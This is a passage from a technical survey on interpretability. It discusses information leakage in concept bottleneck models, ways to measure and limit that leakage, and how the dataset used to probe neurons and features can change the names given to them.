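In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by narrowing the bottleneck to a single concept. They used 36,369 knee X-rays to predict the severity of arthritis, which doctors can judge from ten clinical concepts. They trained models with one of these concepts at a time and compared them with a model given the concept's true value. The table gives the typical error in the predicted severity grade (root mean squared error).

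| Second network's input | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Scores, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Scores, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, a single concept was almost as useful as all ten. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.44 using the model's score and 0.80 using the concept's true value, so most of the useful information in that score was unrelated to the concept.

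Margeloiu and colleagues also made heat maps of the pixels that each CUB concept depended on. For "wing pattern" the maps covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour" they missed the leg, even with independent training. The team cautions that the heat maps may be unsuitable for this purpose. The labels may also be partly responsible, because every bird of a species has the same labels, so a network can predict leg colour well by identifying the species.

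Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that training the first network without the final label does not prevent most leakage, contrary to what the X-ray results suggested. They trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. The true concept values therefore gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even, and guessing would be right half the time. With sequential training, the model was right 69% of the time.

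The first network was not trained on the odd and even labels, but its score for "is a 4" depends on how much an image looks like a 4, which differs between a 9 and a 0, for example. The second network learned to use these differences. A rule over true and false values could not use them, because "is a 4" is false for both digits.

Even meaningless concepts can carry hidden information. Mahinpei and colleagues invented concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of possible images and labelling one side of each boundary "true" and the other "false". The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time with only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

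| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from true and false values | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The 78.3% result is not concept leakage in the sense used here, because the information is in the true and false values themselves. The answers to a hundred arbitrary questions about an image reveal a lot about it. Still, the result means that high accuracy is poor evidence that a list of concepts makes sense. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) explains this mathematically. If a simple boundary can separate the classes in a network's representation of the images, the classes will very probably stay separable when the representation is replaced by random concepts, provided the number of concepts grows in proportion to the representation's size.

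Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, three independent properties were each true half the time, and the label was "yes" if at least two were true. The model was given only two of the three as concepts. When those two agree, they determine the label. The other half of the time they differ, and the label depends on the third, so a model that uses only the true values of the two concepts can be right at most 75% of the time (the paper gives this limit as 83%, which is too high). Jointly trained models exceeded 90%, and each of the two concept scores also carried information about the missing property. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not reliably help, because the unit often failed to learn it.

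### Corrections that make the answer worse

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez compared these models with "hard" ones, whose second network accepts only true or false for each concept. They also built a hard model that predicts concepts one at a time, using its earlier predictions, so it can learn, for example, that an animal with scales doesn't have fur. The table shows their results on CUB. In the middle column, an image counts as right only if all 112 concepts are right.

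| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Scores, sequential training | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Scores, joint training, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, one concept after another | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ = 0.01, the model almost never got every concept right but still identified 82.1% of the birds. Even a model that was right on 94% of individual concepts would get all 112 right only about 0.1% of the time if its errors were independent.

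The table also exaggerates the benefit of hard concepts. The first network learns from the concept labels alone in both the hard model and the independently trained one, so leakage cannot explain the gap between 68.0% and 48.1%. The gap more likely arose because Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data and the independently trained one for 60. On their second dataset, hospital records, both models trained for 20 passes and scored 38.7%.

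The clearest evidence of harm came when Havasi and colleagues replaced more and more of the predicted concepts with their true values, which should improve the answers. The independently trained and hard models did improve, but the sequential and joint models got worse. They still made mistakes when every concept was correct, because the corrections had removed the hidden information in the scores.

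### Measuring the extra information

Comparing a concept's score with its true value gives a direct measure of leakage. Let C be the true value, Ĉ the score and Y the label, and let I(A; B) be the mutual information, which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms:

- **Task leakage:** I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). The score says more about the label than the true value does.
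- **Inter-concept leakage:** I(Ĉ; C′) > I(C; C′), where C′ is another concept. The score says more about that concept than the true value does.

In the example with two equally common species, both have a yellow forehead, so the true value provides no information about the species. The score identifies the species exactly, which provides one bit of information. The task leakage is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

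Real scores vary continuously, so the information in them is harder to measure and researchers have to estimate it. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimated it by training classifiers on artificial data. Their measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on which classifier they used.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both kinds of leakage for four designs, with one training run each. Task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for a model with concept embeddings, and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so a rule over those concepts could still misdescribe the model.

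For another measure, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts the concepts from least to most correlated with the label and compares how well their learned and true versions predict it. If the learned versions do better, they must contain extra information. In one of the paper's examples, the score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male".

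*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) tests for leakage without estimating information. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels no longer describe their images, so a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. A higher score is a sign of leakage. The paper reports no such sign for its own design, LC-CBM. The test shows whether a design can beat chance without meaningful concepts, but because it requires retraining, it doesn't show how much a particular trained model leaks.

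### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a fault. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, since labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that recognises reptiles without the concept "scales" must get that information elsewhere or make more mistakes. On CUB, models that limit leakage lost more accuracy when concepts were missing.

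The proposal is to allow "benign" leakage, which raises accuracy without interfering with corrections. Developers do this by also training the model to give the right label when it receives the true value of every concept. The extra information must then be stored where a correction doesn't erase it. This is impossible with a single score, as the yellow forehead example shows, but possible with a longer list of numbers.

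This answers the complaint about corrections well, at least on data like the training data. But Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges 2025 work that found leakage may severely weaken corrections under distribution shift. For example, if new lighting lowered species A's score from 0.9 to 0.7, the forehead would still count as yellow, but the network would output "B".

The argument is weaker for anyone who wants to extract rules. Espinosa Zarlenga grants that a user can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts, but replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. This seems to conflate the two aims that Zhou separated, fidelity and accuracy. A model that uses only true and false values may misclassify many reptiles if it lacks the concept "scales", but a rule over those values can reproduce all its mistakes. A rule extracted from a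 leaky model may be unable to reproduce even the model's correct answers. Leakage may therefore be acceptable for the sake of accuracy, but a rule extracted from such a model needs a warning that part of the reasoning is missing.

### Comparing the remedies

Independent training is the easiest remedy. In the example with two species, the second network would receive only the value "true" for both during training, so it could not learn that 0.9 means A. However, the independently trained model had the lowest accuracy on CUB. Its second network also receives scores such as 0.6 when in use, so rounding them can change its answer.

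Hard concepts replace the scores in the second network's input with true or false values. The hard models of Havasi and colleagues draw 200 possible lists of these values, using the scores as probabilities, and average the resulting predictions. If a concept's score is 0.6, it is false in about 40% of the lists. The second network cannot use information hidden in the scores this way, but the final prediction still depends on the exact scores, so a rule over rounded values may not match it.

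A side channel gives the extra information a place of its own. Havasi and colleagues added up to 100 unnamed true-or-false concepts, which the model learns for itself. When they left out some of CUB's named concepts, this brought the hard model up to the accuracy of a jointly trained one, and corrections still worked. Users can also switch the side channel off and get an answer based only on the named concepts. They can even estimate what share of the useful information those concepts contain:

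completeness = I(Y; named concepts) / I(Y; named concepts and image).

A value well below 1 means that important concepts are missing. The unnamed concepts may still be impossible to interpret, and Espinosa Zarlenga counts such side channels as a form of leakage. But it is better for readers to know that the explanation has a gap. Training the version with a side channel took about 19 times as much computing time as training a simple model on the hospital records, and about six times as much on CUB.

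Other researchers try to reduce leakage without lowering scores. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a real bottleneck should keep all the information about a concept and nothing else, but ordinary training enforces only the first requirement. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty for task leakage during training, which made the concepts more accurate and lowered leakage from 0.208 to 0.145, leaving about 70% of it. *Concept Flow Models* arranges the concepts in a tree so that each prediction uses only those along one path, which makes random concepts much less likely to be enough for accurate predictions.

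### Learning the concepts and the rule together

Even without leakage, an extracted rule may not mean what it appears to mean. Consider a recogniser that reads two binary digits one at a time. It must read them correctly to get every label right when the rule is fixed in advance as AND. But if the system also has to learn the rule, and the digits themselves are unlabelled, it can get every label right while misreading the digits.

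| Digits in the image | Label (AND) | Digits reported after a swap | Answer of the rule "both digits are 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The system has swapped the digits and learned a rule that undoes the swap. Every label is correct, the concepts are strictly true or false, and an extracted rule would have perfect fidelity. But someone who reads "the label is 1 when both digits are 0" would believe the opposite of the truth.

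In this small case, labeling at least one digit and including all four pairs in the training data are enough to identify both the concepts and the rule. The digit label rules out the swap. Without the pair 1, 1, every pair would be labeled 0, and "always 0" would fit the data as well as AND.

CUB meets the first condition, since it has labels for every concept, but falls far short of the second. The 108 concepts that Barbiero and colleagues used allow about 3 × 10³² combinations, but at most 200 occur because all birds of a species share the same labels. Many different rules can therefore identify the yellow-headed blackbird equally well. This may be why the concepts in the CUB rules changed when the team repeated the extraction on different parts of the data, with an average similarity of 35.5%. The similarity was 100% on handwritten digits, where all ten possible combinations occur.

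## Neurons whose meaning depends on the examples used to name them

The concepts in a concept bottleneck model have names before training starts, because people label them in the training images. Most networks have no such labels. A method that extracts rules from such a network starts with conditions such as "unit 106 is active" and has to name the unit afterwards. To choose a name, it runs the network on a set of examples, called a probing dataset, and checks which ones activate the unit. A different probing dataset can produce a different name, even though the network and the rule stay the same.

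### Two ways to name a unit

The simpler way is to take the examples that activate the unit most, often the top ten, and look for something they have in common. The other way is to search for the label that best matches the unit's activity across the whole probing dataset. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended this search from single labels to logical formulas. They studied 512 units of a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and streets. Their probing dataset was ADE20k, a collection of photographs with labels for 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts of objects and colours. The search works like this:

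1. Record the unit's activation at every pixel of every image, and count the highest 0.5% of values as "active".
2. For each concept, mark the pixels where it appears.
3. Score each concept by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels where the unit is active *and* the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.
4. Keep the ten best formulas, extend them with further concepts using "and", "or" and "not", and score the results. Repeat up to a maximum length.

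Suppose the images have a million pixels in total, so the unit is active on 5,000 of them. Mu and Andreas found the last formula below for a real unit, but the pixel counts are invented.

| Formula | Pixels it covers | Active pixels among them | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 / 23,000 = 0.09 |
| Water or river | 23,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 / 24,500 = 0.14 |
| (Water or river) and not blue | 11,000 | 3,300 | 3,300 / 12,700 = 0.26 |

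Real scores are usually lower. On average, the best single label for a unit had an IoU of 0.059, and the best formula with up to ten concepts had 0.099. For unit 106, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excluded football fields reached 0.17. A rule that used the single label would therefore refer to bullrings, even though the unit responds to sports grounds in general.

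A formula can only use labelled concepts. One unit seemed to detect vertical rails, but ADE20k has no label for these, so the unit's formula was "cradle or bus or fire escape". When Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand, they judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things, which no single name can cover. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, add that these formulas describe only a unit's highest activations. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the search may also miss the best formula because it discards all but a few candidates at each step.

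### A neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) applied the simpler naming method to BERT, a 2018 language model. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four collections. BERT's final layer summarizes each sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each of three collections.

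| Collection | Sentences that activated neuron 221 most |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages used for question answering | Begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Describe someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Bolukbasi and colleagues then showed annotators groups of ten sentences without telling them which groups were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups that most activated a neuron, 82% of the groups that most activated a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the neurons), and 14% of the random groups. A pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a particular neuron has a meaning.

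The first of their three explanations is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using BERT's numerical summary of it, so the top sentences in each collection come from different regions of the space of possible summaries.

The second explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The ten sentences furthest out in any direction are often close neighbours, so they share a topic even if the direction doesn't represent a concept. To test this, the team measured how closely the distances among the top sentences resembled the distances between near neighbours. The resemblance was greater for groups with a pattern (0.026) than for groups without one (0.010). This supports the explanation, but both values are very low on a scale from 0 to 1.

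The third is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Some neurons did keep their meaning. The team checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single collection and 1.9% in all four, which is far more than chance would produce. Most patterns found in one collection therefore did not hold in all four, but a few may reflect something general about the model.

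### Pool table or horse

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem with images. Using the single-label search that Mu and Andreas extended, they named 123 neurons of one scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, another set of labelled photographs. The two names were very different for 60 of the neurons.

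| Neuron | Name from ADE20k (IoU) | Name from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.082) | Potted plant (0.194) |
| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |
| 446 | Pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

Neuron 239 might respond to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this possibility, but found that a name chosen using one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other. Researchers commonly require a score of at least 0.04 to accept a name.

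They suspect that the names differ because some concepts are much more common in one dataset. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Rare concepts get low IoU scores because a unit counts as active on 0.5% of all pixels, no matter how few of them show its concept. If dogs cover only 0.01% of the pixels, "dog" can score at most 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, even if the unit is active on every dog pixel. A perfect dog detector would then get another name or none.

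Explanations of whole predictions also changed with the dataset. The concepts that best predicted the answer "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data, while Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. A dataset like the training data gives neurons names that suit the network's ordinary use, and other datasets show where those names no longer fit.

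Other choices also affect the names. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compares a neuron's activation with what is ordinary at that position in a text. Changing the definition of "ordinary" altered the set of named neurons more than drawing new test examples did.

### NeSyFOLD: naming the filters in a rule

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, turn an image classifier into a logic program. The classifier is a convolutional network, and each filter in its last convolutional layer produces a map of where in the image it responds. NeSyFOLD goes through these steps:

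1. For each training image, reduce every filter's map to one number that measures its overall strength.
2. Treat the filter as "on" if this number is above a threshold based on the filter's mean and standard deviation over the training images.
3. Give the table of on and off values to a rule learner, which produces an ordered list of rules with exceptions. One might be "if filter 54 is on and filter 3 is off, the image shows a bathroom".
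4. To name a filter, take the ADE20k images that activate it most and keep only the region where it responds. Score each labelled object in that region, and add up the scores over the images.
5. Name the filter after the best-scoring object, plus any others within a chosen margin. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives the name "cabinets1 door1".

The rules then replace the network's later layers. They were on average about 10 percentage points less accurate than the original network on the seven datasets.

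The paper calls the naming score IoU, but the printed formula divides the overlap by the size of the filter's active region alone, so it ignores how much of the object lies outside that region. Suppose a filter responds to 100 pixels, of which 60 show a wall and 40 show a lamp. The wall covers 6,000 pixels of the image and the lamp covers 50. The printed formula gives the wall 0.60 and the lamp 0.40, so the filter is named "wall". The real IoU is 60 / 6,040 = 0.01 for the wall and 40 / 110 = 0.36 for the lamp. If the software follows the printed formula, it favours large background objects.

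Padalkar and colleagues checked the names on new predictions by evaluating how well they fit the images that the rules classify. They used three of the seven datasets, each with three types of scene.

### Home offices with two kinds of bed

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. It has no filters that each detect a local pattern, so its units are harder to name. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) replaces the final layer with 128 new units and retrains the network. The retraining pushes each unit towards 0 or 1, keeps most units off for any given image, and makes images of the same class more likely to activate the same units. The rule learner from NeSyFOLD then generates rules over these units.

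The rules make the final decision, and their accuracy averaged 98%, against 92.9% for an ordinary vision transformer. On ten types of room, the rules scored 94% and the ordinary transformer 76%. The improvement must come at least partly from the new training, so these results don't show how well rules could describe an ordinary vision transformer.

A program names each unit using the ten images that activate it most. It compares heat maps of the regions the unit responds to with the labelled objects and chooses the best match. Padalkar and Gupta print the rules for the ten rooms with and without these names. The system applies the first rule that fits, so each rule also requires that the earlier ones failed. The table combines these conditions for three of the rooms.

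| Answer | Units | The same condition with names |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 14 on, 83 off | Bed 1 but not bed 2 |
| Home office | 14 on, 83 on | Bed 1 and bed 2 |
| Waiting room | 14 off, 83 on, 5 off | Bed 2 but not bed 1, and no bathtub |

Few waiting rooms contain a bed, so "bed" is probably a poor name for unit 83. The two units look more like digits in a code for room types, with 1-0 for a bedroom, 1-1 for a home office and 0-1 for a waiting room. Training would encourage such a code because it optimizes the units to separate the classes and doesn't require them to detect objects. Another rule in the same list uses the unit named "floor" to identify a kitchen.

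Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some names can be misleading. In a simpler task with three rooms, they looked at the top images for three units and found that only one responded consistently to a single object, a bed. They recommend inspecting the heat maps by hand but report no test of the names on images that were not used to choose them.

### Testing the score behind a name

A name can fit the top examples and still be too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron responds to the dogs and the cat, so its correct name is "pet".

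| Proposed name | Recall: active images that fit the name | Precision: images fitting the name that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Only IoU picks out the right name.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for the scores researchers use. The missing-labels test removes a random half of a correct concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. Only five of the 18 scores clearly passed: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

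Recall never fell in the extra-labels test. This is a problem for NeSyFOLD, whose printed formula has the same form as recall, applied to pixels. It is also a problem for the common practice of showing people a neuron's top images and asking whether a name fits them, because this measures only recall.

Mixing top examples with random ones doesn't solve the problem. On ordinary samples, correlation fell as it should in 99.9% of the extra-labels tests. When half the examples were those that activated the neuron most strongly, it fell in only 60.3% of the tests. Friedman and colleagues used a similar mixture to test their rules for attention features in GPT-2.

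Passing both tests is a minimum requirement for a score. The tests don't show whether the probing dataset is suitable, so they would not reveal that neuron 239 gets a different name on Pascal. Oikarinen and colleagues also advise evaluating a name on different data from those used to choose it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) adds a separate step to the naming process to check each proposed concept.

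### When the inputs change

Many researchers now name the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons. Each feature has a direction in the network's activation space, and researchers fit this dictionary of features to a particular set of inputs. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the inputs change, for example to another language.

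They show that the network may then use different directions, which the old dictionary captures less well. A case with two dimensions makes this concrete. Suppose that activations on the new inputs have an average squared size of 10 along their main direction and 1 at right angles to it. A dictionary that can represent only one direction loses at least 1. If its direction is 30 degrees off, it loses an extra

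(10 − 1) × sin² 30° = 2.25.

For larger networks, Lim and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on this extra loss that both grow with the square of the mismatch between the dictionary and the directions in use.

Their remedy rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then adjusts it, using unlabelled examples of the new inputs. In their experiments, the repaired dictionary reflected the network's computations at least as well as one retrained on the new data. Each feature is still active on exactly the same inputs as before, but Lim and colleagues warn that its meaning and effects may have changed, because they also depend on its direction. Someone who repairs a dictionary this way should therefore check the features' names again.

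### Symbols taken from the images

*Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts with the names instead of the units. A language model writes the rules, and a vision-language model checks whether each condition holds in an image. The symbols in these rules can still be badly grounded, even though the rules don't describe the inside of any network.

An earlier system, Symbol-LLM, gave the language model only the name of each class. For basophils, a type of white blood cell, it came up with "presence of allergic response". Basophils do play a part in allergies, but nobody can see an allergic response in a picture of a single cell. Concept-RuleNet tries to avoid such symbols:

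1. A vision-language model lists visible features in a sample of training images from each class.
2. A language model uses the class name and these features to propose symbols.
3. It combines up to three symbols into a rule, and keeps the rule if it rates its plausibility above 0.7.
4. For a new image, a vision-language model estimates the probability that each symbol is present. A rule's score is the lowest of its symbols' probabilities, and a class gets the score of its best rule.
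5. The final answer is a weighted average of this score and the vision-language model's own prediction.

The table gives accuracy with InstructBLIP, one of the three main models tested, in percent.

| Images | Model alone | With Symbol-LLM | With Concept-RuleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 11.55 | 13.56 | 18.09 |
| Skin conditions | 5.05 | 5.05 | 8.54 |
| Land use from satellites (UC Merced) | 41.33 | 48.00 | 57.33 |
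| Satellite scenes (WHU) | 14.28 | 14.28 | 20.40 |
| Animals and plants | 52.13 | 52.65 | 53.21 |

Using the images helped on every dataset. On the UC Merced images, adding visual features to successive stages raised accuracy from 48.00% to 57.33%, which supports the idea that the features caused the improvement. But the medical results are poor in absolute terms. Random guessing among the eight blood cell types would be right about 12.5% of the time.

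To test the symbols themselves, Sinha and colleagues used InstructBLIP to estimate how likely each one was to appear in the training and test images. Concept-RuleNet's symbols scored higher on both. Including test images is an advantage over many naming methods, but InstructBLIP could barely tell blood cells apart. Ratings from human experts would be more convincing for the medical images.

A visible symbol can also be a bad reason for an answer. For example, a system that takes its symbols from the CLEVR-Hans training images may well produce "gray cube", which would be grounded in those images but still be the wrong rule.

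### Is a rule with a wrong name still useful?

A unit's name doesn't affect the system's predictions. The system checks whether unit 83 is on, and would classify the ten types of room equally well if every unit were called by its number. An engineer can also see from the numbered rules which units decide each answer.

A unit's name matters once people rely on it. Someone who reads that a waiting room has "bed 2" may expect the system to fail on waiting rooms without beds, and may overlook what the unit detects. Editing the rules is riskier still. Padalkar and Gupta suggest using extracted rules to correct biases in future work, but an engineer who removed a condition because its name sounded irrelevant could affect something else entirely. Reusing the unit in another system carries the same danger as the self-driving car's "red light" that also covered pedestrians. *Interpretability is in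 the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) likewise argues that people can interpret a system's concepts only if these match the meanings people give them, so accurate predictions are not enough.

A cautious compromise is to keep the unit's number in the rule and list the name as a hypothesis, with the probing dataset and the score that produced it. An engineer can test the hypothesis by changing an image. Mu and Andreas did this with a unit whose formula included igloos and which made the network more likely to answer "clean room". When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". They chose their examples by hand, so this doesn't show how often such names are right. But an engineer could test unit 83 the same way, by pasting a bed into pictures of different rooms and checking whether the unit switches on.
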